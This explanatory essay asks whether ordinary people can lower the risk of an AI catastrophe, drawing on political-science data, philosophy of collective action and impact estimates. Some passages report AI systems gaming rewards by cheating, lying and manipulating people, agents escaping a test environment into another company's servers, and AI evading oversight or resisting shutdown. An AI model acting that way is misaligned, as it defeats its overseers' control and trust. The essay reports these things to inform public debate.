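# Can one person without large resources reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and how should humility bear on the answer?

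## What is being asked, and what the words mean

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe disagree about who can help prevent it. Some think only rich people, experts and people in well-placed positions have any influence. Others think ordinary people can also lower the risk by talking to those around them, writing to lawmakers, giving money or changing jobs.

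The first view, the powerlessness claim, is that a person without large resources cannot meaningfully change the risk. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (January 2025) that "most people are acutely aware of AI but powerless". In his account, the people with influence are the employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military. Almost everyone else "does not have the chance to meaningfully do something about it".

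Hobbhahn was describing the public in the late 2020s, in an imagined scenario that ends badly. He called the scenario his middle case among catastrophes, not the outcome he expects overall, and he thought it plausible that AI development would go very well. The passage is still relevant because the people he names as influential hold the same posts today.

Stephen McAleese replied in March 2025 with a list of things that average people can do: learn the subject, talk about it, test AI models, summarise research, give money, join protests, and avoid doing harm. He granted that the rest of humanity might be bystanders, but thought this view too pessimistic. By "average" he meant the typical reader of a specialist forum on AI, who is quite different from the typical citizen.

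Rob Wiblin published a longer list on 25 November 2026. He works for 80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people on careers that address large global problems, and his list is for people who cannot switch to working on AI risk full time. He argues that each person's effect is modest, but that the public's combined effect, which would come through governments, is probably larger than that of the AI companies. He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue lacks salience, meaning it is not yet very important to them. If it became more important to them, he argues, politicians would act for fear of being blamed for a disaster. He adds that the US government could stop the race if it wanted to, because the work depends on a few thousand experts and on expensive machines from a handful of factories.

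Hobbhahn and Wiblin agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Like Wiblin's account, Hobbhahn's scenario includes a public that dislikes AI, does not treat it as a core issue when voting, and has no movement strong enough to force a change. Hobbhahn treats the low priority voters give AI as part of the scenario, while Wiblin thinks an ordinary person can help raise it. Whether that can happen in time is a factual question that neither text settles.

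### What an AI catastrophe is

In an AI catastrophe, advanced AI causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or a disaster of comparable size. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the major figures in the field signed it, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

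Hobbhahn lists five ways in which things could go wrong:

- a war that starts because one state has gained a strategic lead in AI, or because another expects it to
- deliberate misuse by a country or organisation, for example to develop a new pandemic
- a company that becomes too powerful for any government to control, and seizes power
- a country that gains a decisive advantage over all others, and does the same
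- a rogue AI, which no person, company or government controls.

Rogue AI needs the most explanation. Developers train modern AI models, in part by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot be sure what tendencies this training produces. Paul Christiano helped invent one of the main training methods and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that he argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

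For humans to lose control, AI systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The Inside Privacy article adds that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely. Computer Weekly reports that the same assessment found AI systems were not yet capable of causing such a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might become capable.

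That assessment came out before the summer of 2026. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later reported, based on 11 weeks inside Anthropic, that the company's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. Many readers took this as a sign of approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

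There are reasons to be cautious about both events. The accounts of METR's work and Christiano's lectures come through 80,000 Hours, which campaigns for a slower pace, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Christiano thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but he says the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

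### Three meanings of "meaningfully"

Hobbhahn's word "meaningfully" can mean three things. A person's effect may be large in absolute terms, measured, for example, by multiplying the number of lives at stake by the change in their chances of survival. It may be large compared with other people's effects. Or the person may be pivotal, meaning that the collective outcome would have been different without their act.

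*Example.* A nurse spends her free Saturdays for a year visiting her elected representatives and persuading colleagues to do likewise. Suppose that this lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a hundred million. (The figure is invented, and it assumes that her visits help rather than harm.) About eight billion people are alive, so her year saves 80 lives on average:

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 80

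That is a large effect by most standards. Suppose a minister's adviser lowers the same probability by one in a hundred thousand. The nurse's contribution is tiny by comparison, because the adviser has done a thousand times as much. She is also almost certain not to be pivotal, because the chance that what she does on Saturdays determines whether humanity survives is about one in a hundred million.

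The 80 lives are an expected value, the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. They are also a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if the nurse acts and what happens if she doesn't. Someone who tells her that she will not change the outcome is right, and so is someone who tells her that her year was worthwhile, because they are answering different questions.

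McAleese's case depends on this distinction. He accepts that in many fields the top contributors achieve far more than the average ones, but replies that an average contribution may still be large in absolute terms. Wiblin's point is about the combined power of the public, which does not by itself show that any one member has a large effect. If a million letters persuade a government to act and 900,000 would have been enough, any one writer may have changed nothing. Judging the effect of a single letter requires a further argument about how likely one more letter is to change the outcome.

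The claim that ordinary people are powerless is easy to defend if it only compares people, since the head of an AI company clearly has more influence than a nurse. If it means that the nurse's effect is negligible in absolute terms, it needs evidence that the true size of that effect is far below the invented figure.

### Which resources, and which person

"Large resources" covers four things. Wealth pays for research, campaigns and, at the extreme, the tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines that Wiblin says the pursuit of superintelligent AI requires. Rare expertise is something money cannot quickly supply. Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware laboratory, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers in the world work on ways to verify how AI chips are being used. A position inside an AI company or a government gives someone access to decisions, even on a modest salary. A large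 audience lets one person reach many others at once; over a million people a year visit the 80,000 Hours website.

Hobbhahn's list of influential people is based on position. It includes a mid-level employee of a frontier AI company (one of the few firms that train the most capable models) but not a billionaire with no connection to the industry. The popular version of the powerlessness claim also counts the rich and famous as influential. The difference matters when someone offers a case as evidence. If an engineer changed her company's policy from within, her success shows what someone in her position can do, but it is little evidence of what her neighbours could have done.

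People without wealth or fame fall into three groups. Most are members of the general public who have heard of AI and may dislike it, but have not studied the risk and do not rank it high among their concerns. A much smaller number are worried outsiders who have read a good deal about the risk but have no access to the places where decisions are made. McAleese wrote for them, and Wiblin largely does too. The third group is insiders, such as a junior researcher at an AI company or a civil servant in a technology ministry. Strictly speaking, the powerlessness claim does not cover insiders, because their position is itself a large resource. Many still feel powerless, because an employer can overrule or dismiss any one of them.

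Ranking the three groups from weak to strong would be incomplete. Wiblin argues that insiders cannot show politicians what ordinary people think, because there are far too few insiders and they are not ordinary people. People can also move between groups. In *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, sets out a plan for moving into work on AI risk within months and mentions a need for lawyers, historians and economists as well as engineers.

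### Milestones, deadlines and confidence

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as the ability to replace a top researcher. A good one spreads probability over many years. A deadline is the date after which a given person's effort can no longer affect the outcome. It depends on who the person is and what they plan to do, though people often treat the timeline and the deadline as the same date.

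For some plans, the deadline falls well before the milestone. Milton points out that before anyone can rely on verification hardware, someone has to design, test and manufacture it, and both sides of a treaty have to trust it. An engineer who waits until the negotiations to start will be too late. A person who hopes to influence policy from a national security post has a similar problem, because entry is slow and many roles require a security clearance.

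For other plans, the deadline may fall after the milestone. In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI that far exceeds human ability arrives six months to three years after AI that transforms the economy, and humans keep a good deal of influence in the meantime. A phone call to a lawmaker, which takes an afternoon, could still make a difference during that period.

Hobbhahn also recommends "triage mode", in which people are wary of any project without a clear path to results within one year. This is advice about how long a project should take if timelines are short, not a forecast that everything will be over in a year, and he did not think that everyone should adopt it at once. Christiano's warning is easy to misread in the same way. He thinks that a large group of AI models acting outside anyone's control might try to bring down a government, and might succeed, "as early as next year". That is the early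 end of a range, so it does not mean that only one year remains.

Epistemic humility means holding beliefs no more firmly than one's evidence and reliability warrant. Epistemic modesty is a stronger rule that requires moving towards the view of people who are equally or better informed. Suppose the nurse, after a month of reading, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 50 per cent, and then learns that most specialists put it much lower. Humility requires her to ask how well a month's reading can support any such number, while modesty requires her to lower her estimate. But the modesty rule is clear only when better-informed people roughly agree, and they disagree about loss of control.

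Humility applies equally to the belief that nothing one does will matter. That belief is a confident claim about how companies, governments and the public will behave over several years, though it may sound humble because it claims little influence for the person who holds it. It needs as much evidence as the belief that one year is left.

The question has two parts. How much can one person without large resources change the probability of an AI catastrophe, and by what means? How sure of a short deadline must that person be before giving up a job, savings or other plans because of it?

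## The case that only money, expertise and position matter

The strongest argument for the powerlessness claim has four premises:

1. A few executives and researchers make the decisions about the most capable AI models.
2. The companies that build these models have far more money than the people who want them to slow down or take more care.
3. Money shapes government policy, so ordinary citizens cannot use the state to correct the imbalance.
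4. In research, a few people produce most of the valuable results, so an average person who retrains in AI safety adds very little.

If all four premises are true, a person without large resources has no good way to reduce the risk. The premise about government matters most, because a government can overrule even the richest company.

### Who makes the decisions

In *Something big is happening in AI* (February 2026), Matt Shumer, who works in the industry, wrote that he had "almost no influence over what's about to happen", and that the same was true of the vast majority of people in AI. In his account, "a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies", including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are shaping the future. A longer version of the essay, which Twyman (2026) reposted in *Something Big Is Happening For Sure*, gives as a reason that a small team can manage a single training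 run (the long computation that produces a model) over a few months and end up with a system that can change the direction of the whole technology.

Shumer runs a start-up whose products depend on large AI models, so he is well placed to know how little such firms can do about the models. He is less likely to know how many people make the decisions inside the frontier companies, and he gives no source for his "few hundred". He also does not consider whether outside pressure could work. Almost all his advice to readers is about adapting, by learning to use the tools, building up savings and rethinking what they tell their children.

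According to Twyman, the essay had 82 million views on X. For a while, Shumer had a large audience, which is one of the four large resources. But a view count cannot show whether the essay changed any decisions at a frontier company.

Even if only a few hundred people choose what to train, other people can limit their choices. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million political donation amid heavy pushback from the company's employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. This is a small example, since it involved a donation rather than a decision about a model, and the employees had positions inside the company. But each of them had little power alone, and together they restrained someone with much more.

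### How lopsided the money is

Wiblin, in his list for 80,000 Hours, puts the machines needed to pursue superintelligent AI at tens of billions of dollars. On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. It had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Taking $20 billion as the low end of "tens of billions", the machines cost 250 times as much:

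$20,000 million ÷ $80 million = 250

The comparison is rough. It sets equipment against political campaigning, and it leaves out what charities and the companies themselves spend on safety research.

In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of frontier AI companies to become very rich as their employers go public, and thinks some will spend their money on changing AI policy. He doubts that the money will be used well, because Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations, most of them committed to similar tactics, and because spending that is too narrow and too visible can provoke opponents.

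This forecast partly supports the powerlessness claim. The new donors are insiders, and as they give more, an ordinary donor's share of the total shrinks. But if Leicht is right, money will soon be less scarce than organisations able to use it. Founding or staffing an organisation does not require a fortune, though it may require political experience, which is also scarce.

A more basic reply is that stopping a project costs much less than building it. A government can forbid a training run without matching the company's budget. The companies' wealth is decisive only if it also lets them control what the government does.

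### Whether policy follows ordinary citizens

The best-known evidence that ordinary people's opinions do not affect policy comes from two American political scientists, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens assembled survey questions on 1,779 proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the change took place within four years. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups.

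In 2014 Gilens and Page used a statistical model to estimate how strongly policy follows the preferences of each of three groups (average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups) when the other two groups' preferences stay the same. They concluded that average citizens, for whom the estimate was close to zero, have "little or no independent influence".

If that is correct, anyone who hopes to reduce AI risk through public opinion has a serious problem, because voters could become far more worried about AI without changing what the government does.

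Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, replied in 2015 that policy usually matches what people on middle incomes want, because they and the affluent mostly want the same things. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answered that getting the policy one wants is different from having influence over it. A person on a middle income may benefit from a decision that politicians made to please somebody else. This distinction is important for a person deciding whether to act, because she wants to know whether her efforts would change a decision, and she can't learn that from the fact that she agrees with people who have influence.

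In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on 89.6 per cent of them. Of the 185 proposals on which they disagreed, the rich got their way on 98 (53 per cent) and middle-income people on 87 (47 per cent), a gap small enough to be due to chance.

When the rich and the middle disagreed about a change, the rich were more likely to get the change they wanted. Changes that only the rich favoured passed 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for changes that only the middle favoured. Overall, about two in three of these disputed proposals failed. This matters for AI because anyone who wants new limits on AI companies needs a change to pass, while a company that opposes those limits only needs it to fail.

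### The error that Enns found in 2026

A decade after his first reply, Enns (2026) offered a more damaging criticism in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. In Gilens's full data, proposals with more support in any income group were more likely to be adopted, though the relationship was weaker for the poor than for the affluent. To tell the groups apart, Gilens looked only at proposals on which they differed by more than ten percentage points. Among those proposals, the relationship nearly vanished for the poor and the middle-income group.

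Enns showed that the choice creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

Suppose there are four equally large sets of proposals, with the invented adoption rates below. The affluent support two of the sets more than the poor do, and the poor support the other two more.

| Support among the poor | Adopted, where the affluent are keener | Adopted, where the poor are keener | Adopted, all proposals |
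|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | (no proposals) | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | (no proposals) | 40% | 40% |

In both middle columns, proposals pass more often when more of the poor support them. In the last column, the adoption rate is the same at every level of support among the poor, so the poor appear to have no influence. The pattern disappears there because the proposals the affluent prefer pass more often in general and also have the least support among the poor.

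Removing the error does not prove that politicians listen to the poor. Enns simulated policy that followed only the affluent, and the corrected method still found a relationship between policy and the preferences of the poor, because the two groups' opinions are very similar. He concludes that these data cannot show which income group politicians respond to. He also argues that the model Gilens and Page used in 2014 is too sensitive to an uncertain correction for survey error to settle the question.

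Enns then treated the public as a single group and compared it with organised interests. Policy followed the public at least as closely as it followed business groups. His estimates were 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business, where a higher number means a closer relationship, but the difference was not statistically significant. He adds that nobody can be sure this model is the true one.

None of this research covers the very rich. The "affluent" in Gilens's data are people at the 90th percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of just over $155,000. Enns gives the example of a household with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued to Enns that rich people do seem to rule, and that influence must rise steeply towards the top of the income scale. In their exchange, which Gelman published in *Is government policy actually “virtually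 unrelated…”?* (2026), Enns agreed that influence differs greatly across that range, but said that a study of the 90th percentile cannot measure the difference.

The opponents of AI regulation include billionaires and some of the most valuable companies in the world, so the research on teachers' households has limited bearing on them. That research gives no good reason to think the public has no influence, but it also cannot show that the public would win against such opponents.

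### What AI money achieved in the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 are a more direct test. Two networks of political groups spent heavily on them. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules, and its money comes from Anthropic, the Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety. NDTV Profit gives these totals:

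| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, winners | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of the report.

The win rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would probably have won without it. Only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Most of the money went into primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Leading the Future thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked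 committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Individual races are more informative, but their results are mixed. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, even though Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite late support from pro-industry groups. NDTV Profit puts that support at more than $4.1 million, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026), put it at $4.8 million. They also report that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million in Texas, where Republicans lost nearly all the statewide races.

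These defeats show that a large sum can fail when the public mood is against it. They do not prove that voters punished AI money, because it was a very good year for Democrats and AI was only one of many issues. Money also does not guarantee a politician's loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

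The industry still has the defender's advantage. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Lawmakers friendly to the industry can therefore help block a bill even if they are too few to pass one.

But the industry wants legislation too, a national law that would override state AI laws, and that is just as easy to obstruct. Leicht writes that AI safety groups rejected a draft of such a bill in 2026, and that one of them ran advertisements against a sponsor. He thinks the bill would probably have failed anyway, and he regrets the tactic because the draft also contained real safety measures.

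Nearly all the money on both sides came from wealthy people and companies. The midterms therefore support one part of the powerlessness claim, that a person without wealth has almost no effect on total campaign spending. They give much less support to the idea that this spending decides the outcome.

### Whether only the best researchers matter

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total. If research impact has this shape, a handful of people produce most of the progress in AI safety, and the typical researcher produces very little.

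Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and each person's impact is inversely proportional to their rank, so the person ranked second has half the impact of the person ranked first, and the person ranked tenth has a tenth. The top-ranked person then accounts for about 13 per cent of the total impact, the top ten for about 39 per cent, and the person ranked 500th for about 0.027 per cent.

These figures are invented. Shumer's "few hundred researchers" does not provide real ones, because he was counting the people who shape AI without measuring what each contributes. The general pattern is plausible, though, and McAleese grants it.

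Even in the example, the lower-ranked half of the researchers together produce about 9 per cent of the progress. If the whole field greatly reduces the risk, a small share of that reduction may still be worth spending a career on.

People also do not know their rank before they start. Someone equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 ranks would produce, on average, 0.1 per cent of the total, almost four times as much as the person in the middle, because they might land near the top. Humility limits this reasoning, since a person with no technical background should not assume that every rank is equally likely. They may do better in work where their existing skills are unusual.

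The heavy-tail argument also applies only to work in which talent can substitute for numbers. One outstanding scientist may achieve more than a thousand ordinary ones, but a senator cannot learn how many constituents are worried about AI by hearing from one of them, however talented.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the AI safety field long relied on the idea that a small group of very clever people could save the world without the public's help. Many of its members deliberately avoided publicity for fear of setting off a race to build superintelligence. The article argues that their silence left room for industry lobbyists and populist politicians. It cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, whose main complaints about their own community were that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. The sample is small, but the heavy-tail argument would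 place these experts near the top, and some of them thought the field had been wrong to dismiss public outreach.

### Whether the public could outweigh the companies

Wiblin argues that the concentration of AI development gives the public power. The fewer experts and factories an industry depends on, the easier it is for a determined government to restrain. The machines AI runs on also sit in enormous buildings at known locations, so they would be hard to hide.

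Shumer estimated that a "few hundred" researchers are shaping the technology, and Wiblin estimated that a "few thousand" people know enough to pursue superintelligent AI at all. These estimates are compatible because they are of different groups.

The obvious objection is that China would carry on. Wiblin answers that a treaty would be in both countries' interest if both thought the race too dangerous. If China disagreed, he suggests the United States could share technical evidence of the risks, offer concessions such as looser export controls on chips, or make threats. His last resort is sabotage, and he thinks US operatives have probably already penetrated China's AI projects. This is the weakest part of his case, because he gives no evidence for that guess and sabotage could provoke the kind of war that Hobbhahn lists among the possible catastrophes.

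Everything in the plan depends on the US government treating AI risk as its first priority, or perhaps its second or third. Wiblin acknowledges that it does not do so now. The evidence on how much voters care is mixed:

- In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. This measures opinion, not salience.
- Exit polling also found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.
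- HR NEWS reported just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

The difference may partly arise because people tend to express more concern when a question names AI than when it asks them to rank all their worries. The 56 per cent also includes people who object to data centres. HR NEWS says that this backlash has more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears, so a voter who wants a data centre moved to another county may not want a treaty with China.

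Still, Wiblin answers the claim that the public as a whole is powerless. Governments can restrain AI companies, the best available data do not show that governments ignore ordinary citizens, and the companies' allies lost some expensive elections in 2026. The public may or may not come to care enough in time.

The argument gives any one member of the public much less reason to act, because she could agree with all of it and still stay at home. Judging whether her own participation would matter requires an estimate of how much one person contributes to a collective result, and evidence on how lawmakers respond to the people who contact them.

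One person can have a share of the public's influence only if the public has some. After the dispute over Gilens and Page, the evidence no longer supports the conclusion that the public has none.

Believing that they are powerless may also help make people so. In his 2015 rejoinder to Gilens, *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns suggested that headlines about politicians always ignoring average Americans could discourage people from taking part in politics, and so reduce their influence. He did not test this possibility. One person who gives up for this reason changes very little, but if millions do, politicians have less reason to listen to any of them.

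## How to estimate what one person's effort is worth

Nobody can observe the effect of one letter, donation or career on the probability of an AI catastrophe, so anyone who wants to know its size has to calculate it. The basic formula multiplies three quantities:

expected lives saved = chance that the effort changes the collective outcome × reduction in risk if it does × lives at stake

A person without large resources usually has a tiny chance of changing a collective outcome, which is something many people bring about together, such as a law, a treaty or a body of research. The estimated value of that person's effort is this chance multiplied by the billions of lives at stake, so if the estimate of the chance is a thousand times too high, the estimated value is too.

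### The chance that one vote decides an election

Elections are a good place to start, because polls let us estimate the chance that one vote decides the result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated this chance a week before the 2008 US presidential election, using forecasts for each state. The president is elected through an electoral college, in which each state has a set number of votes. A single voter therefore decides the election only if a candidate needs that voter's state to win and the count within the state is a tie. They multiplied the probability that the state would be necessary by the probability of a tie if it was.

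The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

Such a small chance can still be worth taking, because a president affects so many people. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans (an invented figure). The average vote for that candidate is then worth $500 to the country:

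300,000,000 × $100 ÷ 60,000,000 = $500

A vote in Colorado is worth $3,000. That is a good return on an hour spent waiting to vote, though almost none of it goes to the voter.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more general argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). He assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. From the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, he shows that one vote's chance of being decisive cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. His proof covers elections with a single count, not an electoral college. In a larger country each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Voting therefore does more good than harm overall when the average citizen would gain more from the better candidate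 winning than the voter gives up by voting.

A voter may also reasonably doubt that she can tell which candidate is better. This doubt is separate from how much influence she has, and would remain even if her vote were certain to decide the election.

### One supporter in a million

*Example.* A campaign for a binding slowdown of AI development has a million supporters, who all contribute equally. Together they raise the chance of a slowdown by 2 percentage points. A slowdown would cut the risk of human extinction from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. (All these figures are invented.) The campaign therefore lowers the risk by

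0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 400 microdooms, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. An equal share is 4 in 10 billion per supporter. With eight billion people alive, each supporter saves about three lives on average:

8,000,000,000 × 4/10,000,000,000 = 3.2

This assumes that the campaign can only help, but it might also do harm, for example if a less careful country takes the lead. If it has a 70 per cent chance of working as described and a 30 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value falls to 40 per cent of the original (70 − 30), which is 160 microdooms, or about 1.3 lives per supporter. The expected value would be zero if harm were as likely as help.

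The example also leaves out any new supporters that each person recruits, and it assumes that the slowdown would come in time.

Dividing the total by a million gives the average share, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference one more supporter makes. The two can differ greatly. Suppose each doubling of the campaign adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a slowdown. Growing from one supporter to a million takes about 20 doublings, so the campaign as a whole still adds 2 points. But the next person to join adds only about a fourteenth of the average share, or 0.23 lives, because most of the increase came from the early supporters.

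Other campaigns have the opposite pattern. If lawmakers ignore an issue until many people complain, the early supporters achieve little by themselves and the later ones achieve more than average.

### Thresholds and buffers

Many collective outcomes change in jumps, since a government either signs a treaty or does not. In 2011 the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that one person's expected effect can equal the average even then. His example is buying a chicken. A shop does not order a new chicken after each sale. It orders a batch of, say, T chickens after every T sales. A customer who does not know how many people have bought one since the last order has a 1 in T chance of triggering the next batch, so the expected effect of the purchase is still one chicken:

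1/T × T = 1

Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross have made the same argument about becoming a vegetarian. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes all three and replies that people often know too much for the argument to work. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer who buys one shirt should expect to cause about one more to be printed. But the expected effect is close to zero, because there is almost no chance that exactly 18,000 other people will buy a shirt that month.

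If Richard's monthly sales follow a bell curve, with 95 per cent of months between 14,000 and 16,000 shirts, the chance of landing exactly on the threshold is about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that chance by the 5,000 extra shirts gives a rough expected effect of 0.00000006 shirts.

The gap between Richard's usual sales and his threshold is a buffer. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of buffers. For example, shops sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford, regardless of small changes in the price of beef. He concludes that one person's chance of making a difference depends much more on how far away the threshold is than on how many other people are involved.

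Political campaigns have buffers too. A senator in a very safe seat may vote the same way whether 50 or 500 constituents write to her. If a bill is 30 votes short, persuading one more senator will not pass it that year.

But buffers cannot make everyone's contribution negligible if the campaign achieves something. If the million supporters join one at a time, the differences they make must add up to the campaign's total effect. Budolfson quotes Allan Gibbard making this point about people who cheat on gas rationing. If the total is 400 microdooms, the average difference is 4 in 10 billion. A buffer that lowers one supporter's effect must either raise somebody else's or lower the total.

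Richard Yetter Chappell makes a related argument in *When is inefficacy objectionable?* (2020), that the strongest reasons for thinking one person should not bother are equally reasons for thinking the group should not. If a buffer is so large that one more supporter is pointless, a few thousand more may be pointless too, in which case the campaign was not promising to begin with.

The disagreement is therefore about what a person knows about her own position. Richard's customers have years of sales figures, but nobody has comparable records of how many worried voters it takes to produce an AI treaty, so the threshold could fall within a wide range. If the campaign could reach part of that range, the average share is a reasonable first guess. A supporter should raise her estimate if she learns that a decision is close and lower it, perhaps by a factor of thousands, if she learns that it is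 far off.

### Helping without making a difference

In some cases there may be no threshold. Derek Parfit imagined ten thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby who each have a pint of water. The people can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to be shared equally. If most people contribute, the men's suffering will ease. But one pint gives each man only about a drop more, which seems too little for him to feel.

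The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks there is still a reason to add one's pint, because an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress towards the result from superfluous ones. Someone who adds a pint while the men still need water may be making progress, even though none of the men feels the difference it makes.

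Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, does not think that taking part is enough by itself. She considers the idea that people should add their water to express solidarity with the thirsty men. If that were the whole reason, they could hold up a banner and keep the water. In another example, a vending machine sells granola bars to starving hikers at four dollars each and gives no change. A ten-dollar bill buys two bars. Adding an eleventh dollar would feed nobody, and having joined in would not make that dollar useful.

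A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why anyone should help if the result will be the same. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, a paper on Nefsky's view, takes its title from this question. Nefsky's answer also doesn't put a number on the value of helping. It may give a worried citizen a reason to write to a lawmaker, but he can't use it to decide whether to spend the evening on that or on earning money for a charity that prevents malaria. To compare the two, he needs expected values. He can usually estimate them because, even if thirst has no thresholds, political campaigns do, since a lawmaker's office counts letters and a legislature counts votes.

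### Estimates for careers in AI safety

People have also tried to calculate the value of working full time on AI safety. The mathematician Timothy Gowers advises an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring mathematicians into the field. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1 per cent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

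That is correct if 0.1 per cent means a tenth of a percentage point, or 1,000 microdooms. If it means a thousandth of a 10 per cent risk, the answer is about 800,000 lives. Either way, it is the combined effect of all the mathematicians, and Gowers presents it as a hypothetical, not a forecast.

Estimates of what one person's effort is worth differ enormously, even when they assume a field of the same size. The table shows what four sets of assumptions, all of them guesses, imply for a field of 350 people.

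| Assumption | Person | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| The 350 people cut the risk by 10 points | The average member | 286 |
| The same, but a tenth of them do 90% of the good | The member in the middle | about 30 |
| Each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 1.2 points | The 351st member | about 49 |
| Growing to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points, in equal steps | Each new member | about 10 |

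Taylor (2022) made an early estimate of this kind in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*. He gave researchers a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in the cases where AI would otherwise pursue the wrong goals, and divided that by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that this was an average, and that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of 1,000. Taylor then added a correction for the effect of adding one more person.

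Two figures from April 2026 differ mainly because of a guess about what the whole field can achieve. The low figure in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assumes a 1 per cent chance that the field cuts the risk by one percentage point, and divides the result among 10,000 researchers, which gives 0.01 microdooms each. The middle figure assumes a 50 per cent chance of a five-point cut and 2,500 researchers, which gives 10 microdooms each, a thousand times as much. The guess about the field accounts for a factor of 250, and the number of researchers for a factor of 4. A researcher saves one life per year of work on the low figure and one every five minutes on the middle figure.

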